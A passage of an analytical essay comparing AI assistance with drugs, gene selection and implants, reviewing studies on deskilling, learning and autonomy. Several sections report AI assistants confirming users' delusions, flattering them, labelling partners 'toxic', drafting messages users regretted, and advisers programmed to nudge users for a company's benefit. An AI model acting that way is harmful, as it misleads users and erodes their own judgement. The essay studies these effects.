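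| **Can the user undo it?** | A single dose wears off | No | Mostly, by stopping | Only with more surgery, and perhaps not fully | She can stop, but may have to relearn skills |
| **Who consents?** | Usually the user | The parents | Usually the user | Usually the user | Usually the user; parents or schools for a child |
| **Do children inherit it?** | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| **Who controls it afterwards?** | The user, dose by dose | Nobody | The user | The user, her doctors and often the manufacturer | The user and the company |

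These entries rest on very different kinds of evidence. The stimulant figures come from placebo-controlled experiments, while the figures for embryos come from statistical models. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Roberts and colleagues could combine modafinil studies from different years because modafinil is always the same molecule. By the time a study of an AI assistant appears, the company may have replaced the model the researchers tested.

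### Which objections apply to AI assistance

Using an ordinary AI assistant carries no surgical risk, though following bad medical advice from one can still cause harm. The objection that later generations will inherit a mistake mostly does not apply either. Parents who rely on assistants may teach their children to do the same, but the children can learn other habits.

The charge of eugenics also has little force against AI assistance, because using an assistant doesn't involve deciding who will be born. There is still a related worry about who decides what a good mind is like. Fekete distinguishes eugenics from imposing an approved mental life on people who already exist, which he calls a form of mind control. Offering millions of people the same assistant isn't mind control, because they can argue with it or ignore it, but it could come closer if an employer or a government required them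 to follow the assistant's advice.

Habermas's objection is weaker but still relevant when the user is a child. Parents can give a five-year-old an AI tutor without her informed agreement, and it may influence how she learns to reason. She still encounters the tutor as something separate from herself and can criticise what it taught her when she is older, so it is more like an upbringing than a genetic choice. One difference from an ordinary upbringing is that a company may decide how the tutor behaves, and may change that behaviour partway through her childhood.

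This dependence on a provider is much greater for AI than for most bodily enhancements. Someone who relies on a stimulant also depends on a manufacturer and may suffer in a shortage, but many companies can make the same molecule, and pills already bought will work whatever happens to their maker. The historian's assistant, however, would stop working as soon as the company withdrew it.

Remote changes are the more unusual problem, because an AI company can alter a product people are already using, while a drug company has to put a new ingredient into a new batch of pills. The change may improve the product, but it may also serve the company. Erler and Müller discuss the possibility that a manufacturer programs an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the manufacturer or its business partners. They suggest optional certification, which Norway's financial sector has begun to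 try for automated advisers. Certification is harder to apply to a model that changes every few months, because the certificate covers only the version inspectors examined.

The last difference is that an AI agent might be able to do the whole task by itself. A stimulant, a gene or an electric current can't write an essay, so researchers can measure its benefit by comparing a person's performance with and without it. If an AI agent could write the essay alone, researchers also need to compare the person and the AI working together with the AI working alone.

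In the invented essay scores, the student scored 60 alone and 85 with an assistant. If the assistant would have scored 75 alone, they did better together than either would have separately. If it would have scored 85 alone, her involvement may have added nothing to the mark, and if it would have scored 90, she made the essay worse. Judging a stimulant requires only the student's scores with and without it, and here those two scores are the same in all three cases. Adding the assistant's score alone shows whether the result needed her, a question that hardly arises for a student on Adderall, though it doesn't show whether she learned anything.

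### A brain implant run by AI

An implant that uses AI is a good test of this sorting because it works inside the body but depends on software. Suppose a company offers healthy people an implant that detects when they are struggling to memorise something and stimulates the brain to help. An AI model controls the timing and strength of the stimulation, and the company updates the model remotely. No one has shown that such a device would improve a healthy person's memory, but suppose it does.

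An implant carries all the risks of surgery, but it doesn't raise the objections about heritability and eugenics, because it leaves the wearer's genes and reproductive choices alone. The traditional objections to bodily enhancement therefore don't always apply together, and it is more accurate to tie each one to the feature that causes it, such as an operation or a choice of embryo. The same is true of the objections to AI. For example, an implant with fixed settings and no connection to the company that makes it could not be changed remotely, although the wearer might still need the company for repairs.

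Connecting an implant to an AI assistant makes the problems of both worse. A student who dislikes an update to her AI assistant can open a rival's app, but someone with an implant may need another operation to switch. If the company fails, the wearer could be left with hardware in her brain that nobody maintains. Her consent also covers less than it seems to, because she agreed to surgery based on what the first version did. It would be reasonable to require fresh consent for any update that substantially changes the stimulation, and to let her keep the old version if she refuses.

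The company also has to choose the implant's goal, and Fekete points out that engineers must turn a wish such as being less anxious into a target a machine can measure. A device that aims to reduce reported distress might relieve the distress, or it might only make the wearer less inclined to report it. A company might also prefer a treatment that keeps customers coming back over one that leaves them satisfied and able to stop. The makers of an ordinary AI assistant face similar temptations, but their product can influence users only through what they read or hear.

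An implant could change the judgement its user would rely on to evaluate it. Fekete gives the example of someone who seeks relief from anxiety and afterwards no longer values the caution that anxiety gave her. She may be content, but the treatment partly caused her contentment, so it can't be independent evidence that the treatment was good for her. Yet giving her earlier self the final say would rule out changes that people deliberately seek. Drugs can also change a person's judgement, but a single dose wears off, and the person can then reconsider. Someone with a device that keeps adjusting itself to her responses may never get that chance unless she can switch it off for a while.

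Whether the AI could do the task alone depends on what the implant does. A wearer whose implant helps her form memories still has to learn the material and use it, but a language model that sends finished answers to her implant could have produced them without her. Nyholm describes a man who plays Go by following moves that AlphaGo chooses and sends to his earpiece. Putting the earpiece inside his skull would not improve his understanding of the game, and the surgery would put him at risk of a brain infection.

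## What AI use does to a person's own abilities

The man with AlphaGo in his earpiece is no better at Go once the earpiece is gone, but he was never trying to learn the game. Students and trainee programmers who use AI usually do need to learn something. Researchers have measured how AI use affects them by taking the AI away and testing them again, in mathematics, reading, programming and chess.

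### Practising with an AI assistant

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and they then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to the language model GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. These are the estimated average scores out of 100:

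| Help during practice | Practice | Exam, without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no statistically significant effect on exam scores.

GPT Base might have done harm by misleading students, since it gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this possibility one problem at a time. Most of the chatbot's mistakes were logical, and these made little difference to how students did on the matching exam question. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they used the chatbot as a crutch. Students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned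 less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In their first experiment, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, some of them with an assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 73 per cent in the control group, and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got very few of the first 12 right, which removed weak participants mainly from the group without AI. A larger second experiment used a pretest instead. The AI group then solved 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent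 in the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 per cent and the control group 89 per cent.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group, and the few who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent. But people chose these approaches themselves, so those who ignored the assistant may have been more motivated to begin with.

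Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They were not significantly faster than the others, and afterwards they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because the people working alone had run into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

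| How they used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

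The groups are very small and people were not assigned to them, so the averages are only suggestive. Still, the first and last groups both had the AI write their code, and they differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the popular reading of this paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. It proves neither, because the AI users took about as long as everyone else, and a quiz on a library they had first seen an hour earlier doesn't measure general intelligence.

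Participants in online experiments may also ignore the rules. Shen and Tamkin found in their pilot studies that between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so for the main study they changed recruitment platform and relied on screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use outside help, and cheating in either group could have distorted their results.

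The most famous study of AI and writing is weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, but that may only mean they had less to do while the chatbot was helping. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT had to write without it. This was their first unaided essay in the study, whereas the comparison group had already written three.

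In *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a larger trial they plan to run with 160 students. They argue that a single test after writing measures learning at only one moment, so they will also track pupil size and blood flow in the brain while the students write.

### Which designs help people learn

AI help can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT hints produced significantly larger gains than no hints, though the gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly.

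Students learn less from hints when they can also ask for the full answer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month experiment with more than 200 students in chess clubs. All received automatic tips at important moments in their games, and one group could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. The students who got only automatic tips improved by 64 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for those who could also ask for help. The gap remained weeks after the training ended. No group trained without AI, so the experiment can't show whether help on demand is worse than no help.

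Students in the on-demand group began cautiously, but by the end they asked for the best move every three or four turns. They told the researchers they knew this would hurt their learning. Strong players also overused the help, and those who played for enjoyment were only somewhat more restrained. These findings cast doubt on the common advice that schools should simply teach students to use AI responsibly.

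In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues examined whether more structure around an AI tutor improves learning. In some versions of their mathematics practice, students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. The three-in-a-row rule alone did not improve scores on a later test. Combining it with AI produced only marginally significant gains, mostly on one exercise the students had practised. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if its rules forbid it to supply answers.

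The better designs make students try first and then use AI to respond to their attempts, while the worst results come from giving students answers on demand. Even GPT Tutor prevented a loss in learning but did not produce a gain. A more capable model may not change this, because a chatbot that is right more often is also easier to depend on. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

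Evidence about critical thinking in general is weaker. In *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, Yan, Fang and Zou (2026) surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates and found that those who used AI more rated their own analytical skills more highly. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey that found the opposite association. Neither survey can show cause, and self-ratings are doubtful evidence, since the students in Turkey misjudged what they had learned in a single lesson. Yan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students using ChatGPT wrote essays as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did less to monitor and direct their own thinking.

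### Experienced doctors without their AI

Most of these experiments show people learning less than they otherwise would. Losing an existing skill is a different harm, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

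Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study of nineteen doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After AI was introduced, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 procedures they performed without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

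This study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment on deskilling, so the doctors' workload or their patients could have changed in the meantime, although the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk say that the fall appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors, and they call it a change in behaviour. That description is suitably careful, because doctors who have come to expect the software to point things out may look less attentively, and they might recover quickly once they know they are working without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as reassuring and favours the opposite conclusion, that doctors learn from the software in the long run.

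Nobody knows whether AI is weakening skills across the population. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage data show what people do with AI but not what they could now do alone. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

### What the person adds

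Even if people will always have AI to hand, so that only their performance with it matters, we can still ask what they contribute. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better separately. The combination tended to beat both when the person alone was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, while creative tasks showed more promise.

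The AI systems in that review are now old, but the Turkish experiment shows the same problem with a chatbot. GPT Base gave the right answer 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it directly, yet students using it averaged only 42 out of 100 on the practice problems. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the students had limited time and graders marked their work against a rubric, but the students seem to have added little to what the chatbot could do. In the fractions and Trio experiments, the assistant could supply a complete solution, so participants could succeed by copying it.

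Espeso-García (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cites more favourable evidence from Labedzki that people who guided and refined an AI system's output produced more innovative and practical solutions than people or AI alone. This fits the more promising results for creative tasks in the 2024 review. But as models improve, people outperform them less often, and a person's contribution depends more on catching the model's mistakes or on having information it lacks, such as what she wants her essay to argue. The programmers with AI did worst on the questions that tested whether they could catch mistakes. People who learn with AI may therefore fail to develop the skill they need to improve on what it produces.

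### The atrophy argument

The worry that AI weakens the mind is older than these experiments. In 2018, Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, examined a version from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People develop and keep the ability to think by doing mental work themselves.
2. AI assistants remove the need for much of that work.
3. So people who rely on AI assistants get worse at the tasks they hand over.
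4. The decline spreads to their thinking in general, partly because the internet already keeps them distracted.
5. The ability to think deeply is valuable, both in itself and for solving life's problems.
6. So relying on AI assistants makes people's lives worse.

Carr supports the first premise with the "generation effect", the finding that people remember and understand material better when they have to work at it. In one experiment, people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Those whose software showed them the allowed moves were quicker at first, but those without this help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

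The second premise is true of only some uses of AI. A student who asks for the answer skips the work, but one who asks for objections to her essay may do more of it. Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they hand over, and the newer experiments support him, at least for beginners who ask for answers.

The fourth premise has the least support, because the experiments tested people on the same kind of task they had practised, not on their thinking in general. The closest evidence is that participants in the fraction and reading experiments gave up sooner, and a habit of giving up could affect almost anything a person tries. But Liu and colleagues measured giving up on three more problems of the same type, and the effect was not significant in their largest experiment.

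Danaher's main objection is that losing an ability can be worth it. His bank's software now tracks his spending and suggests a budget, a task he found extremely boring and had always failed at. He has probably lost some ability because he no longer keeps track of his spending in his head, but he saves more money. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued more generally in 1911 that operations of thought are like cavalry charges, limited in number and best saved for decisive moments. Carr replies that people may not spend the effort they save on anything important, and may lose the ability to do so. Danaher answers that the saved effort could matter a great deal to some people. Research on scarcity suggests that worrying about money takes up mental capacity, so an assistant that reduced this burden could help a poor person think better.

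Danaher concludes that it is probably best to avoid AI assistance when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. This rule seems sensible for private life, which is all he means it to cover. It is too permissive for professional work, because one large practical benefit would justify almost any loss of skill.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

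Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who wants to invest his retirement savings without learning how to invest. He delegates the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and accepts that his own skills will remain undeveloped. This seems reasonable, because he values investing only for the money and his pension would probably survive if the adviser failed for a week. He still needs to know enough to notice if the adviser is steering him towards expensive products, but that takes much less skill than choosing investments.

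The same reply is less convincing for medical diagnosis, because the person who bears the cost of the doctor's lost skill is the patient. Suppose that the whole six-point fall in the Polish study was due to AI, and that AI raises detection by *g* points above the doctors' original rate whenever they use it. A hospital then finds more adenomas overall only if

**share of procedures with AI > 6 ÷ (6 + *g*)**

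To find more growths than before, the hospital has to use AI in more than half its procedures if *g* is six, and in more than two thirds if *g* is three. A hospital that uses AI in nearly all its procedures could find more growths even though its doctors have become worse without it, while one that shares a few machines could end up missing more than before.

This calculation leaves out the next generation. The Polish doctors had already built their skill over thousands of procedures, but a trainee who always has the software may never acquire it. Espeso-García makes this point about work generally, since people starting a career learn from the routine tasks that AI now does. Some diagnostic skills will still become obsolete, as tasting urine to test for diabetes did when a reliable test completely replaced it. But a hospital that expects its doctors to check the AI still depends on the old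 skill.

Moral reasoning is the hardest case for the reply. Erler and Müller argue that someone who always deferred to an AI adviser on weighty ethical choices, and could only repeat its rationale, would have failed to develop an important part of herself as a person. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) considers what would still be worrying about an AI with no technical faults, and takes its answer from the philosophers Eisikovits and Feldman: the loss of *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. This seems right about decisions such as whether to forgive a brother or report a colleague. Other people may ask the person who made such a decision to explain it, and "the assistant advised it" explains little. The concern seems less right about questions such as which charity prevents the most malaria per pound, where it is sensible to ask an expert.

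Erler and Müller's preferred solution is a "Socratic" adviser, an idea from Lara and Deckers, which prompts people to work out better opinions for themselves. GPT Tutor is roughly the mathematical equivalent, and its results suggest that a Socratic adviser might preserve people's ability to reason without necessarily improving it. The chess experiment suggests another difficulty, because anyone with a Socratic adviser on her phone could probably ask another app for a verdict instead.

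### How this compares with dependence on a drug

A student who takes Adderall still has to write her own essay, so she still gets the practice. If she becomes addicted, the drug harms her body and her behaviour. When a student uses an AI assistant, the harm comes mostly from the practice she misses when it does the work for her.

Reliance on AI can resemble a drug habit. The chess players used more and more help even though they knew it was bad for them, and Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that having an AI tutor is like keeping a big jar of cookies in the kitchen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the habit could reinforce itself, because people who get used to receiving answers in seconds find unaided work slower and more tiring by comparison, and so become more likely to ask for help next time. This resembles drug tolerance, in which repeated doses change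 what feels normal. But the experiments lasted only about 15 minutes and did not test this mechanism directly.

A test given right after people lose access to the AI is also hard to interpret. Some of the participants who skipped fraction problems, for example, may just have been annoyed at losing their assistant. Later tests are more informative, so the gap that lasted for weeks among the chess players is stronger evidence of a real difference in learning.

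The losses are sizeable compared with the gains from stimulants. In Turkey, the fall in exam scores with GPT Base was about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the same size as the average gain that Roberts and colleagues found for methylphenidate. The programmers' loss was 0.74 standard deviations. These losses can't simply be subtracted from the drug gains, because they concern one recently practised topic, while the drug studies measured abilities such as memory and attention.

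What the user does matters much more with AI than with a stimulant. A stimulant's risk depends largely on the dose and the person taking it, whereas two students can spend the same hour with the same assistant and learn very different amounts. The chess researchers suggest making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting requests per session, though a company that did this might lose customers to a rival that answers immediately.

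None of these experiments followed people who gave up AI to see how quickly they caught up. A student who stops using an AI assistant doesn't go through chemical withdrawal, but she still has to do the practice she skipped, perhaps after her class has moved on to problems that depend on it.

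## Autonomy when an AI system advises or decides

A person can lose a skill without losing autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own judgements and values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She still decides where to go and can still get there. Someone can also keep every ability she has but let an AI system decide whether she leaves her partner, so tests of unaided performance don't measure autonomy.

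### What autonomy requires

Autonomy differs from freedom of action, which is the ability to do what one chooses. A prisoner has little freedom of action, but she may still see her situation clearly and act on her own values in the few choices she has. A man who leaves his wife because a friend lied to him about her was free to stay, but the friend partly made the decision for him.

Autonomy also doesn't require independence from other people. A patient who follows her doctor's advice depends on the doctor, but she still governs her own life if she has good reason to trust him and the treatment serves what she cares about. Sharma and colleagues say deference isn't a problem in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them.

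Intellectual autonomy is narrower. It means directing one's own inquiry by choosing the questions, deciding which evidence to trust and judging when the matter is settled. Lu, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, describe a similar capacity called cognitive autonomy. They argue that people can keep it while using AI, provided they decide when its help is appropriate, evaluate what it produces and control how much of their thinking it does. Theodore, who leaves his retirement savings to an adviser, gives up intellectual autonomy about investing but keeps his autonomy in the broader sense, because he has decided that he would rather spend his time on other things.

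Sharma and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an AI assistant can disempower someone. It can make her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might tell her that the site is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might describe the site correctly but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it might leave her beliefs and values alone but draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she submits because she is short of time.

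The false belief is the least clear case of lost autonomy, because people often make honest mistakes without anyone else governing their lives. A false belief threatens autonomy when someone else controls which mistakes a person makes, as the friend does when he lies about the man's wife.

### The case against relying on AI judgement

The worry that AI advice undermines autonomy can be put in four steps:

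1. A person is autonomous to the extent that her own judgements and values direct what she does.
2. When she relies on an AI system's judgement, she acts on a conclusion that she neither reached nor checked.
3. A conclusion that she neither reached nor checked is not her own judgement.
4. So the more she relies on AI judgement, the less autonomous she is.

The first premise only restates the definition. The second is true of someone who asks an assistant what to do and then does it, but not of someone who asks for the main considerations and weighs them herself.

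The third premise is too strong because it implies that hardly anyone has ever been autonomous. Nobody has personally checked most of what they believe about medicine, law or history. The patient's decision is still her own because she has judged the doctor to be competent and acting in her interest, and she would find another doctor if she stopped thinking so. Someone could rely on an AI system in the same way.

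Relying on an adviser reduces a person's autonomy if she has no good basis for trusting it, if she couldn't tell when it had stopped serving her, or if she asks it to decide what she values rather than how to get it. An assistant may know far more than she does about mortgages, but that knowledge doesn't show whether she should want a bigger house or a shorter working week.

### Human advisers and AI advisers

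Erler and Müller respond to the worry about autonomy by arguing that the same considerations apply to human and AI advisers. Users can override an AI adviser's recommendation, or follow it only after thinking about its justification, which could enrich their moral thinking. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to advice merely because a machine gives it. But the same considerations can lead to different verdicts if AI advisers differ from human ones in relevant ways.

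One way AI advisers differ from human ones is in scale. A priest with unusual views on divorce influences a parish, while a widely used assistant can influence millions of people in the same direction. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) cites a finding that recent versions of ChatGPT give mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring whatever produces the best total outcome. Users may not know about this leaning, though for any one of them it may be no worse than the priest's. People often guard against a biased adviser by getting a second opinion, but this helps less if the friend who gives it has consulted the same assistant.

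AI assistants are also constantly available, and unlike the friends Cuffari and colleagues describe, they don't become impatient with a problem. A friend's impatience is unpleasant, but it can help someone realize that she is dwelling on things too much. At the extreme, Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted an assistant about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Few human advisers could be consulted that often. Still, someone with nobody to talk to at three in the morning may be better able to run her life with an assistant than without one.

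The evidence on persuasive skill is less complete. Richter cites studies in which people considered AI systems more trustworthy than human advisers on moral questions, and in which the systems' advice subtly influenced people's moral judgements. Persuading someone with good reasons doesn't reduce their autonomy. The danger is that an assistant can be just as fluent when its reasons are bad, so users lose a cue, such as hesitation, that an honest but uncertain friend would give.

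Finally, the company that provides the assistant has its own interests. So does a financial adviser who earns commission, but his clients can at least ask him about it. An AI company influences the advice beforehand, through training and hidden instructions, and a user may see no sign of this in any one conversation. Cuffari and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's chatbot is instructed to avoid talking about Tiananmen. But companies' control is imperfect, and they also describe how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok contradicted his instructions when answering questions about Gaza.

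Erler and Müller are therefore right about the principle, but applying it consistently requires more caution about AI advisers. A human adviser who served millions of clients at all hours and took confidential instructions from an employer would also need monitoring.

### When the assistant is wrong

Advice that people can override protects their autonomy only if they sometimes do override it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

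In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants were free to ignore it. These were their average scores, including puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot:

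| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the correct answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

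The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot gave wrong answers that people already find tempting, so many participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large for advice that people could have ignored.

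The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, but still followed it more often than not. Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to.

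Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answers with minimal scrutiny. However, they recorded people's answers, not how carefully people thought about them. Some may have read the explanation and found it convincing, and most had no reason to suspect that the researchers had rigged the chatbot. The experiments show that people often fail to override an AI system when they can. But they did not include a human adviser who gave equally confident wrong answers, so it is unclear whether people would do better with a person.

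### Deference in real conversations

The puzzles had correct answers and didn't involve anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues looked for riskier kinds of deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe.

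A transcript rarely shows what a person values or did next, so most of the ratings concern the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or important personal actions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

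Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some wrote, "it wasn't me". These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, people would appear to have acted against their own values in 18,000 of them.

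People usually asked for this help. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Asking for a verdict is a choice, as it was for Theodore. But he had already settled on a goal and delegated the means, while someone who asks whether to end her marriage is partly asking what her goal should be, and Claude has heard only her side.

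These figures could be too high or too low. A conversation with potential for harm may have caused none, while someone who regretted following Claude's advice may never have gone back to say so. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, their classifiers made mistakes, and other companies' assistants may behave differently. Ratings of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 suggest that the problem became more common, but the change might reflect new models, more trusting users or a different group of people leaving feedback. Many friends also call each other's partners toxic, but the study didn't compare Claude's advice with advice from people.

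### Who sets the system's objective

The company that trains an AI assistant largely decides what counts as a good answer to a user's question. In one common training method, the company collects people's judgements about which of several answers they prefer, trains a second model (a preference model) to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. This process rewards flattery if people prefer it.

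User ratings are an unreliable guide to autonomy because people can't penalise harm they don't notice. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

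Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and examined those the model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores had little effect on how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model neither caused nor corrected the problem on these artificial prompts.

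A company can also train a model on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, feedback from a model applying those principles replaces some or all of the human ratings. This makes the objective easier to inspect, but someone still has to write the principles. Richter notes that one version aimed to discourage traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and argues that these concern a system's psychology more than its morality. A system without those traits could still give its users bad moral advice.

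Even if an AI system has an honest objective, the company still designs the choices its users face. Fekete recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Rats neglected their food when the experimenters restricted them to short daily sessions, but not when they had continuous access to both food and stimulation. An AI company similarly arranges its users' choices when it decides whether its app offers a verdict or a question first, and how easy it is to switch.

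Assistants should sometimes give verdicts. Sharma and colleagues admit that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. An assistant that answered every request for a decision with another question would override the considered wishes of people like Theodore in the name of their autonomy. Sharma and colleagues also say that a person's immediate safety should come first in a crisis. For most other uses, it would be reasonable to let people choose between advice and questioning, and to require companies to publish their objectives and announce any changes to them. Users could then judge whether the assistant deserves their trust, much as patients judge a doctor.

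### Two designs for moral advice

Building an AI adviser around the user's stated values is one way to stop a company's values from replacing them. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) base their design on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, but the artificial moral adviser would apply the user's own principles, gathering relevant information and correcting for her biases. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would respect and even enhance her moral autonomy.

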